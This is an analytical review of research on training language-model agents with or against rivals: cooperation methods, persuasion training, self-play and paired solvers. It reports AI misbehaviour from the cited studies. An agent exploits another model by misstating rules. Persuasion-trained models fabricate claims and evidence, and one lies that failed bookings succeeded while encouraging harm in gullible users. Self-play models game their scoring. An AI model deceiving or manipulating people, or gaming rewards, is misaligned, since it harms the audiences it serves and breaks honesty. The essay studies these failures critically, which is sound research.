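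The best way for a developer to train an agent depends on how its rivals were trained. Greedy training earns the most against greedy rivals (27.5 points, versus 26.2 for Advantage Alignment), while Advantage Alignment earns the most against Advantage Alignment rivals (41.6 points, versus 30.0 for greedy training). Each method is therefore the best reply to itself, just as in the stag hunt it is best to hunt stag if the other player does and hare if the other player does. Summed-reward training is not the best reply to any method in the table, since greedy training does slightly better even against summed-reward agents.

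Switching to Advantage Alignment lowers a player's average score by 1.3 points when every rival is greedy, but raises it by 11.6 points when every rival has switched. Based on these averages, Advantage Alignment becomes the better choice once about one rival in ten uses it, if the rest are greedy.

This reasoning assumes that developers care about total points. A greedy agent still outscores an Advantage Alignment agent 30.0 to 26.2 when the two meet. If only relative standing counts, as in competition for market share, the greedy agent would win narrowly, even though both would have earned more by cooperating.

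### Pairing agents by seed

Piche and colleagues always paired agents with the same seed. Two Advantage Alignment agents that played each other were therefore exact copies, so the 41.6 points are a self-play score.

When separately trained agents play each other, the failed seeds alone would probably lower the score. Eight agents make 28 pairs, and 12 of those would match a cooperative agent with a greedy one. The averages above give an expected score of about 38 across all 28 pairs, even if cooperative agents from different runs coordinate perfectly.

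Agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves may not cooperate well with strangers. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes benchmarks, including Overcooked V2 and Yokai, where existing methods produce agents that do poorly with partners trained by the same algorithm from another seed. When a game has several good solutions, each run can settle on a different one. This could also happen in Trust-and-Split because the agents talk, and two copies could share a way of phrasing offers that a stranger would misread.

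The problem doesn't always arise. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents trained from five different seeds did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Duque and colleagues ran ten seeds of each method against ten seeds of another in two simpler games, and their Advantage Alignment agents cooperated. Separately trained language models may well cooperate too, but testing this would require repeating each training run with several seeds and having the resulting agents all play each other.

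### Training an opponent to exploit the agent

Constant defectors and greedy agents are weak tests of robustness, because neither has adapted to the agent it faces. Piche and colleagues therefore froze an Advantage Alignment agent and used GRPO to train a new agent against it, rewarding the new agent only for its own points. Across eight seeds, the new agent learned to cooperate and did not find a way to exploit its opponent.

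The same kind of training did succeed against larger models. When the opponent in Trust-and-Split was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and the other player had rock, it would write that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and the other player should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. GPT-5 nano fell for the same trick, although that experiment used only one seed.

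The comparison does not isolate the effect of Advantage Alignment. The frozen Qwen agent had already trained on the game, while the OpenAI models had not and were running at low reasoning effort. The OpenAI models might have learned to ignore false claims about the rules through practice alone.

A learner's failure to exploit an agent is also weaker evidence than its success, because a differently trained attacker might find a weakness it missed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of six defences against 432 configurations of one attack in other reinforcement-learning tasks. The most effective configurations differed greatly between defences. An attack that beats GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be a poor test of an Advantage Alignment agent. Piche and colleagues varied their attacker's seed but do not report a comparable search over its settings.

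A wider range of fixed opponents would also help. Weis and colleagues drew theirs from all strategies that can be described by five probabilities, which are the chance of cooperating in the first round and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These include forgiving, erratic and extortionate strategies, which could reveal weaknesses that constant defection does not.

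### Other models, more players and hidden payoffs

The method has not yet worked on another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen, and in all three seeds the model began producing malformed text after about 400 steps. Tuning the settings for Olmo might fix this.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for any number of players, which multiplies each other player's advantage by the same record of player 1's past and adds up the results. This raises a different problem, because the extra term rewards hurting everyone after a bad run, whoever caused it. Even so, Duque and colleagues had some success in a seven-player harvesting game where apples stop growing back if none are left nearby. When five copies of their best agent played with two exploiters,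 the copies scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a trained exploiter gets 1. No other method averaged more than 0.94. Their agent was the best of ten seeds, so a typical one may do worse.

Advantage Alignment also needs the other player's advantages during training. These are available in self-play, where one model plays both sides, but a company whose agent kept learning against a competitor's agent would rarely know the competitor's payoffs. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that estimates them instead. The agent predicts how the other player will respond to each move, then uses its own value estimates with the roles swapped to guess what the outcome is worth to that player. It learns one policy that adds this guess to its own expected return and another that subtracts it, and switches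 between them depending on how cooperative the other player is.

A single agent of this kind led standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected, whether it was frozen or still learning alongside them. The method assumes that both players have the same moves available and rank the outcomes the same way. Morri and colleagues tested it only in two-player games, where it is always clear who defected.

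## Models trained to win an audience

A greedy agent in Trust-and-Split takes points from the other player. When two sellers compete for a customer, the customer can lose too, because a false claim may win the sale. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models usually won more approval, but also tended to write more misleading or inflammatory text. El and Zou conclude that market competition can lead to a race to the bottom, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the two messages that compete during training come from the same model.

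### The training loop

There are three tasks. The model writes a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product, a campaign speech from a congressional candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. The prompts ask for persuasive text that stays faithful to the source, and they do not mention a competing message. Each task has 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. Training works as follows:

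1. The model writes two messages from the same source, with some private reasoning before each.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads both messages while playing 20 characters. Each has a short biography taken from a film, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. In each role, GPT-4o mini writes its thoughts about the messages, then picks the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like.
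4. The message that most characters prefer becomes training data.

The audience never sees the source, so it cannot check the messages for accuracy.

El and Zou ran this loop with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a small set of added weights in a single pass over the data, so self-improvement lasted for one round. The trained models then competed with their untrained versions on the test sources, so the rivals at this stage differed in training.

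### Rejection fine-tuning and text feedback

The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, teaches the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. For a source a and a winning output m_w, it minimises

L_RFT = −E[log π(m_w | a)]

where π(m_w | a) is the probability that the model gives to that output. Training discards the losing message instead of making it less likely, as GRPO would. A message that wins by 20 votes to 0 also counts the same as one that wins by 11 to 9.

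Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict what each character wrote about the two messages:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ E[sum over the 20 characters i of log π(t_i | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here t_i is the comment from character i, and El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. A comment can contain information that a vote cannot. For example, a customer might like the description of a watch's battery in a pitch but distrust the claim about its screen.

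On average, models trained with text feedback narrowly beat those trained with rejection fine-tuning, winning 50.2 per cent of comparisons in sales, 51.2 per cent in elections and 51.6 per cent in social media. The text-feedback models may have learned style as well as persuasion, because each winning message came with 20 comments by GPT-4o mini. El and Zou acknowledge that the audience may prefer writing that resembles its own. When they trained GPT-4o mini to write for the same audience, text feedback lost to rejection fine-tuning in both tasks they tried. This fits the style explanation, since GPT-4o mini already writes like its audience.

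### What the headline figures measure

To measure harm, El and Zou gave each test message to GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, with a yes-or-no question:

- Misrepresentation: would the pitch probably count as an unfair or deceptive commercial practice, in the sense of US consumer law?
- Disinformation: does the message contain any number that is not in the prompt?
- Populism: does the speech use charged language such as "take back"?
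- Unsafe encouragement: does the post encourage or glamorise dangerous or illegal acts?

The table shows where each headline figure comes from.

| Headline figure | Model and method | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | won 56.3% of comparisons |
| 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% of pitches → 2.60% |
| 4.9% more votes | Llama, text feedback | won 54.9% of comparisons |
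| 22.3% more disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% of speeches → 6.97% |
| 12.5% more populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% of speeches → 30.01% |
| 7.5% more engagement | Qwen, text feedback | won 57.5% of comparisons |
| 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% of posts → 4.79% |
| 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% of posts → 1.86% |

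The "increase in sales" is the number of percentage points by which the trained model beat an even split. Simulated customers had to choose one of the two products, so the experiment does not show whether total sales would rise.

In the abstract, only the social media figures come from a single training run. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales increased misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent, not the 14.0 per cent given in the abstract. The one that gained 4.9 points in elections produced 26.2 per cent more disinformation and 8.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. El and Zou still paired figures from different runs in the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

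Most of the increases in harm are also small in absolute terms. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is a rise of 0.32 percentage points, or about three more pitches in every thousand. If the 1,024 test messages are independent, two samples from an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.7 points, more than twice as much. The rise in unsafe encouragement is also well within what chance would produce, and the two election increases are only slightly larger than typical chance differences. Disinformation on social media is the clear exception, with a rise of 3.1 points compared with a typical chance difference of 0.8. El and Zou report standard deviations, but these come from running the judge three times and do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

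### Where misalignment did not rise

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and harm measure. In the other two, Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and 5.53 per cent with text feedback. Llama still won more likes than before training, so pleasing this audience did not require more invented numbers. With text feedback, Qwen's rate rose and Llama's fell, both to about 5 per cent. The feedback may have pulled both models towards the amount of detail that GPT-4o mini favours, or towards GPT-4o mini's own habits.

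Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, but for a different reason. Rejection fine-tuning gave Qwen almost no advantage, with a win rate of 50.1 per cent, but misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. The rise could be chance, or fine-tuning a model on its own writing may make it less faithful to the source, regardless of which messages won. Training another copy on a randomly chosen message from each pair would test the second explanation.

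El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, the models gained at least as much approval as before in sales and elections, and about as much in social media, but harm fell in 7 of the 20 combinations. The table gives the average relative change in each measure.

| Measure | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
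|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Misrepresentation and populism rose for every model and method with both audiences. That consistency is better evidence than any one of the small increases, although both methods are compared with the same untrained model. The last average in the table depends on a single result, a 77.4 per cent rise for Qwen with text feedback, while the other three combinations of model and method showed falls.

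The repeat also gives a rough idea of the noise. Untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media was 7.78 per cent in one set of results and 5.86 per cent in the other, so differences of about two points can arise without training on either audience.

### The judge and the simulated audience

El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on 20 messages for each measure. Their judgments matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 for every measure except unsafe encouragement, where 16 matched. Twenty messages is a small sample for such rare events. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, those errors alone could account for untrained Qwen's misrepresentation rate, and a check of ten honest pitches would probably miss them.

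The disinformation question is also very narrow. It catches a post that changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80, but it would also catch a correct figure that the model learned elsewhere, and it would miss an invented quotation. It also doesn't separate lies from mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) handles this by first asking a customer-service agent, in neutral terms, what a customer is owed. The test counts false claims made under a business incentive only if the agent answered correctly. When the researchers used this test as a training signal, rewarding honesty reduced deception, but no business-aligned reward increased it beyond noise.

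*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* (2026), an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, calls the small number of simulated personas in the audience a significant limitation. The audience may also be biased. In *Too Good to Be Real* (2026), language models asked to write more engaging answers added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations, whereas real engagement was more closely linked to emotional and expressive writing. If GPT-4o mini also favors evidence, it may reward posts with more figures, including invented ones, more than people would.

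El and Zou tested one result on people. They showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to 40 participants, two of whom failed attention checks. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.9 per cent with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the gain in sales was real, though weaker than the reported significance test implies, because that test treats repeated choices by the same 38 people as independent. The experiment does not show that people reward false claims, and it did not cover speeches or social media posts.

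### Training for an audience without a rival

Even if the harm is real, competition may not have caused it. The "rival" in training is another draft by the same model, and the model does not see that draft when it writes. If the simulated customers instead rated each pitch separately and training kept the higher-rated of the two, it would probably keep many of the same pitches, even though this would not be market competition.

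Wei, Desai and colleagues come close to providing the missing control in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They used Qwen3-8B, which El and Zou also used, and the smaller Qwen3-4B. Each model played a prosecutor trying to persuade a single juror, played by another Qwen model, to convict in cases from London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak, and no defence lawyer argued back. The researchers trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

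After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the 8-billion-parameter model raised the juror's probability from 0.1 by an average of 0.86, compared with 0.37 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Both models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained on. So a model can learn to mislead its audience without a rival. The size of the effect cannot be compared with El and Zou's because the task, the learning rule and the measure of harm differ.

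Models can also learn to win an audience when training doesn't compare drafts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users who gave individual replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users while giving others proper advice, even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible.

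Experiments with real people suggest why persuasion and inaccuracy can rise together. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on political conversations between language models and 76,977 British adults, again with no rival. In one experiment with two Llama models, a separate model picked the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn. This increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The most persuasive models and prompts generally produced more factual claims, and those that produced the most claims tended to be less accurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims.

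The same experiment complicates the case against rejection fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 successful conversations increased their accuracy by 4.89 points but had no clear effect on persuasion. Many of those conversations may have come from stronger models, whereas El and Zou's models learned from their own writing.

Rivalry may have an additional effect. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared debates between language models with and without a prompt telling them to compete. The models received no training, but exaggerated self-praise, inflammatory language and aggression appeared mostly with the prompt. El and Zou's prompts contain no such instruction, so their experiment does not test this effect.

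In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied more direct rivals, with two agents bidding for a client's contract. An agent could rewrite its own instructions after seeing how a session went, including what its opponent said. When the prompt allowed deception, one rewrite raised the win rate of Qwen3-Max-Preview from 12 to 56 per cent, and its deceptive claims became more frequent. But even before any rewriting, in single-round bidding with no mention of deception in the prompt, the six models made false claims in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions. The bidders always had a rival, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of rivalry either. That would require training matched models on the same audience with and without a rival.

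### When competition could protect the audience

Competition could also work in the audience's favour. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows mathematically that a user who consults several misaligned models can, under certain conditions, do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. The main condition is that a weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's. For example, a buyer might care equally about price and durability, while one provider's model ranks products only by price and another's only by durability. An equally weighted average of the two models' goals would match the buyer's, even though neither model is a good adviser alone.

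*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different goals. It finds that competition works under weaker conditions when providers can tailor their models to each user than when everyone gets the same one.

El and Zou's experiment lacks the variety these results depend on. Two drafts by one model are likely to share faults, and the audience cannot question either draft. Models with different training might expose each other's false claims, or they might all learn to make whatever claims win over the audience.

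### Proposed remedies

El and Zou suggest checking for harmful behaviour during training and using feedback from real people, who may know enough to penalise fabrications. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected their election job as unsafe, but accepted the sales and social media jobs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a less worrying case, in which developers optimised chatbots for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 rounds, with safety checks. Engagement rose and violations of instructions fell by 78 per cent. This shows that training for engagement need not make every kind of behaviour worse, though a chatbot that follows instructions better is not necessarily more truthful.

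Wei and colleagues tested several remedies. Listing acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt and fine-tuning on honest examples both helped at first, but the benefit faded as the models trained for persuasion. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better. Over 200 training steps, this penalty cut the number of such strategies by 57 per cent in the smaller model and 55 per cent in the larger. It also limited the gain in persuasion to about 27 per cent in the smaller model and 26 per cent in the larger, compared with roughly 75 and 130 per cent when persuasion was the only goal.

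The best results came from combining the penalty and the prompt with honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. This reduced misaligned strategies by 72 and 61 per cent and increased persuasion by 31 and 49 per cent. The penalties mostly reduced coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change its belief, and did less to reduce false or distorted claims. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed how often they used misaligned strategies. However, the same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so the prosecutors may partly have learned which tactics it fails to detect.

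## Two models trained as each other's rivals

A rival that keeps learning can serve as a training partner because it becomes harder to beat as the model improves. Researchers have trained language models against copies of themselves, a method called self-play, and some have asked whether a different model makes a better partner.

### One model playing both sides

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker), and a simple negotiation. The winner scores 1, the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0. The same weights play both sides, as in the experiments by Piche and colleagues, so the rivals keep improving but do not differ in training.

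Playing both sides creates a statistical problem. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so training on raw scores would reinforce the first player's moves partly because of the better starting position. Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) corrects for this by keeping a running average score, b, for each game G and each role p. After each game:

b(G, p) ← α·b(G, p) + (1 − α)·R_p(τ)

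A(G, p) = R_p(τ) − b(G, p)

R_p(τ) is the player's score in that game, and α is 0.95, so the average moves slowly. Training then reinforces the player's outputs in proportion to the advantage, A. For example, suppose the first player has averaged 0.4 and the second −0.4. If we ignore the small change from the latest game, the first player's advantage is 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss, while the second player's is 1.4 for a win and −0.6 for a loss.

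Without RAE, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning within 200 training steps, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". With RAE, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters.

They then tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 winning games by the larger Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores.

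| Starting model | Before training | After imitating Qwen3-32B | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The reported gain of "up to 10%" is in percentage points. The three base models gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, but the two models that had already been trained to follow instructions or reason at length gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Other kinds of training might therefore have produced some of the larger gains too. The game results also suggest this. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best self-play model had an average win rate of 59.5 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent for its base model and 57.6 per cent for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

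Later work makes imitation look better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, used a language model to write 26 new games, then expanded the collection into hundreds of variants. RAE works poorly on a collection this large, because it keeps a separate average for every variant and role, and most variants come up only a few times. Li and colleagues instead subtract

b = (K·ȳ + κ·m) / (K + κ)

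where ȳ is the average score from K other plays of the same game in the same role, and m is a prediction based on the game's rules and size. They set κ to 4, so the two estimates count equally when K is 4.

Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B's play raised the smaller model's average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Training it to imitate the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems instead raised the average to 60.8, so most of the improvement probably came from the teacher's reasoning and not from competition.

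### Opponents that do not learn

Liu and colleagues also trained models against three fixed opponents. Training failed against an opponent that moved at random. Training against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite helped at first, but the gains levelled off below those from self-play. The table shows win rates during training.

| Training step | Model trained against Gemini, playing Gemini | Self-play model, playing its version from 16 steps earlier |
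|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model learned to exploit a static opponent. But genuine learning would also raise the win rate, so the smaller benchmark gains are better evidence for their view. The self-play win rates are equally ambiguous, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self.

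A model's results against copies of itself can also differ greatly from its results against other models. In the hidden-role game Werewolf, *SocialGym* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of its games as the werewolves against other models, but 37 per cent against itself.

A copy's one clear advantage as a training partner is that it is equally strong. Under both RAE and GRPO, a model soon learns almost nothing from its games if it always wins or always loses.

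To test the effect of opponent strength, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, had Qwen2-7B-Instruct play six different games against a random player, a copy of itself and search programs of varying strength. The model won 57 per cent of games against the random player, but only 5 per cent against the strongest search program. Games against the copy produced the most varied moves, and training on them improved the model most. Games against a weak search program produced less data than self-play, and repeating that data to match the amount made the results worse. The experiment supports training against an equal, but it does not show that the equal should be a copy, because the copy was the only language model among the opponents.

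In a more direct comparison, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, 2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base to write mathematics problems with answers and another to solve them. The problem-writer's reward increased when the solver failed more often, within limits. The solver averaged 38.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 35.1 when a single model did both jobs.

Freezing the problem-writer lowered the solver's average by between 1.1 and 4.4 points for all six base models tested, which suggests that the solver benefits when its partner keeps learning. The 3.2-point advantage of two models over one is harder to interpret. It need not come from differences in how the two models reason, since the pair has twice as many weights and each model has only one job to learn.

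### How Agon works

In these problem-writing games, only one side solves the problems. Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, has two models solve the same problem and lets one of them read the other's work. Each training step works as follows:

1. The drafter writes eight solutions and learns from them with ordinary GRPO.
2. The challenger reads a summary of each draft, with the final answer removed. It writes one solution for each draft, after a warning that the draft may be wrong.
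3. GRPO compares the challenger's eight solutions with each other and updates its weights.
4. The models swap roles for the next step.

If a is the draft and b is the challenger's solution, the challenger's reward is

R(b) = 2c(b) + c(b)·[1 − c(a)] + 0.5φ(b)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the format score. Apart from φ, the challenger gets 2 points for a correct answer, or 3 if the draft was wrong, and nothing for a wrong answer.

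For example, the integral of x√(1 − x²) from 0 to 1 is 1/3. The usual method substitutes u = 1 − x², so du = −2x dx. A draft that omits the minus sign gives −1/3, which cannot be right because the function is never negative between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are four drafts, two of which make this mistake. The challenger corrects one of them, repeats the mistake in the other, and answers correctly after both good drafts. If all its solutions have the same format score, GRPO gives these advantages:

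| Draft | Challenger | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Right | Right | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.23 |
| Right | Right | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.23 |

The bonus doubles the reinforcement for correcting a bad draft and reduces it for solutions that followed a good one.

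A simpler way to reward winning is to add c(b) − c(a), the difference between the two results. Beliaev tried this, and it scored 49 per cent in the main experiment, compared with 46 per cent with no competitive reward and 61 per cent with the bonus. The challenger cannot change whether the draft is correct, so subtracting c(a) does not favour one answer over another. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which cancels the extra weight on c(b). The bonus avoids this problem because its value depends on which draft the challenger read.

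### What the pair gained

The main experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 3,000 hard problems from the DeepMath collection and tested it on another 300. In the test, one model in the pair writes a draft, and the other reads it and gives the final answer. The comparisons below therefore differ in how many times a model attempts each problem.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 23% |
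| GRPO | 1 | 30% |
| GRPO, then revising its own answer | 2 | 35% |
| No training, two samples revised against each other | 2 | 34% |
| Training a single model to revise its own work | 2 | 32% |
| Pair trained without the bonus | 2 | 46% |
| Pair trained with the bonus (Agon) | 2 | 61% |

With two attempts each, Agon scores 61 per cent and GRPO 35 per cent. Beliaev describes Agon as doubling GRPO's score because he compares two attempts by Agon with one by GRPO. Agon gains 38 points over the untrained model's 23 per cent, about three and a half times the 11 points gained by combining two untrained samples. Beliaev puts this ratio at about eight because he measures both gains from GRPO's 30 per cent.

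Agon's drafter scored 46 per cent on its own in one attempt, 16 points more than the GRPO model, despite having only about a quarter as much ordinary solving practice. This is the best evidence that the individual models improved. But Beliaev did not test a drafter from the pair trained without the bonus, so competition may not have caused the improvement.

Agon also beat single-attempt GRPO with larger models and other model families. It scored 70 per cent to GRPO's 46 with Qwen3-1.7B, 71 to 59 with Qwen3-4B, 70 to 50 with Qwen3.5-2B and 73 to 58 with Gemma-4-E4B. Part of each gap may come from the second attempt. On programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 24 per cent with GRPO, 29 per cent in a pair without the bonus and 34 per cent with it.

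Each of these results comes from one training run, and Beliaev used the test problems to choose the better order of the two models. The choice of 300 test problems could explain the bonus's 5-point benefit in programming, but the 15-point benefit in mathematics is too large for that.

Even the larger benefit may have little to do with rivalry. As Beliaev points out, the bonus gives extra weight to correct answers in difficult situations, which could improve learning without a competitor. One could test whether the drafter needs to keep learning by giving the challenger drafts from a frozen model and keeping the same bonus.

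### Equal strength and different mistakes

Beliaev argues that the two models should be about equally strong but make different mistakes. Suppose each solves 46 per cent of problems. If they fail on exactly the same problems, between them they solve only 46 per cent. If their failures are independent, between them they solve 71 per cent, so each model has much more to learn from the other. If one model is far stronger, Beliaev expects the weaker one simply to imitate it.

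Agon does not test either condition. Its two models are small sets of added weights on the same frozen base model, and at the start they differ only by random noise. This makes them about equally strong, but Beliaev did not try unequal pairs or measure how much their mistakes differed.

Keeping each model in a fixed role should make the two less alike, but it reduced the score from 61 to 52 per cent. This fits poorly with the idea that differences between the models drive the gain. However, fixed roles also give each model only one kind of practice, which may matter more than how much the models differ.

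Agon also does not compare a different rival with a copy, which would require a single model to play both roles and receive the same bonus. The model that learned to revise its own work scored 14 points lower than the pair trained without the bonus, so a model may benefit more from another model's draft than from its own. But the self-revising model also had half as many trainable weights and a different prompt.

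Models can benefit from their differences without competing. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let models learn from each other's graded answers to the same mathematics problems. On average, these models scored 3.6 points higher than models that trained alone on twice as many of their own answers. In one pair, the weaker model gained 6.4 points over training alone and the stronger one gained 1.9.

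The method gives less weight to answers from weaker models and to answers the learner would be unlikely to write. Pooling answers without these adjustments left both models in that pair worse than before training. An experiment on rivalry therefore needs a comparison in which the models share answers but do not compete, such as Agon's pair without the bonus.

### Choosing from a pool of fixed rivals

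The rivals in *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) differ more from the learner but do not learn. The learner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trains against stored answers from Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, another language model judges whether the learner's answer beats the rival's. The learner gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and GRPO uses these rewards to update it.

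The method selects rivals by their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength borrowed from chess. The probability of choosing a rival is proportional to

exp(−|difference in ratings| / T)

A small T favours rivals close to the learner's strength, while a large T makes the choice more even. The learner starts with a rating of 1350, and its rivals are rated 1400, 1700 and 2000. With T at 200, the 1400-rated rival plays in about 79 per cent of the first matches and the 2000-rated one in about 4 per cent. As the learner's rating rises, the stronger rivals come to play in most of the matches.

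The table gives results after 500 steps. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, with and without an adjustment for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Scores from a reward model, no rival | 49.0% | 37.4% | 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 35.8% | 7.99 |
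| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2% | 35.6% | 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 34.3% | 7.86 |
| Against the pool | 51.2% | 38.0% | 7.82 |

The pool did best on the length-adjusted score, but only by 0.6 points over training with no rival. It tied with the best single rival on the unadjusted score and did worse than all three on MT-Bench.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the model against Qwen2.5-7B, effectively a frozen copy of its starting version. After 500 steps, the model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, higher than any result in the table, and its AlpacaEval score reached 49.2 per cent during training. A larger or more different rival was therefore not clearly better than a frozen copy.

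The pool's MT-Bench score had been 8.04 after 300 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute the later fall to Qwen3-8B, the most frequent rival by then, which they say got worse. They cite a fall from 8.15 to 7.86, but those are scores of the model trained against Qwen3-8B. Their explanation also cannot be right if Qwen3-8B's answers were stored before training. More likely, continued training against those stored answers stopped helping.

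Results with T at 20 also suggest that when competition is narrow, success against the pool can stop being a good guide to general performance. The learner faced mostly one rival at a time and reached a rating of 2400, the highest of any setting, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 50.8 to 43.6 per cent at step 900.

### How training against a rival fails

Competing players can satisfy the scoring system without doing anything useful. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both write requests and answer them. It was rewarded for low-scoring answers as the writer and for high-scoring answers as the solver. In some runs, play degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when this was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a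 quality score to both players' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

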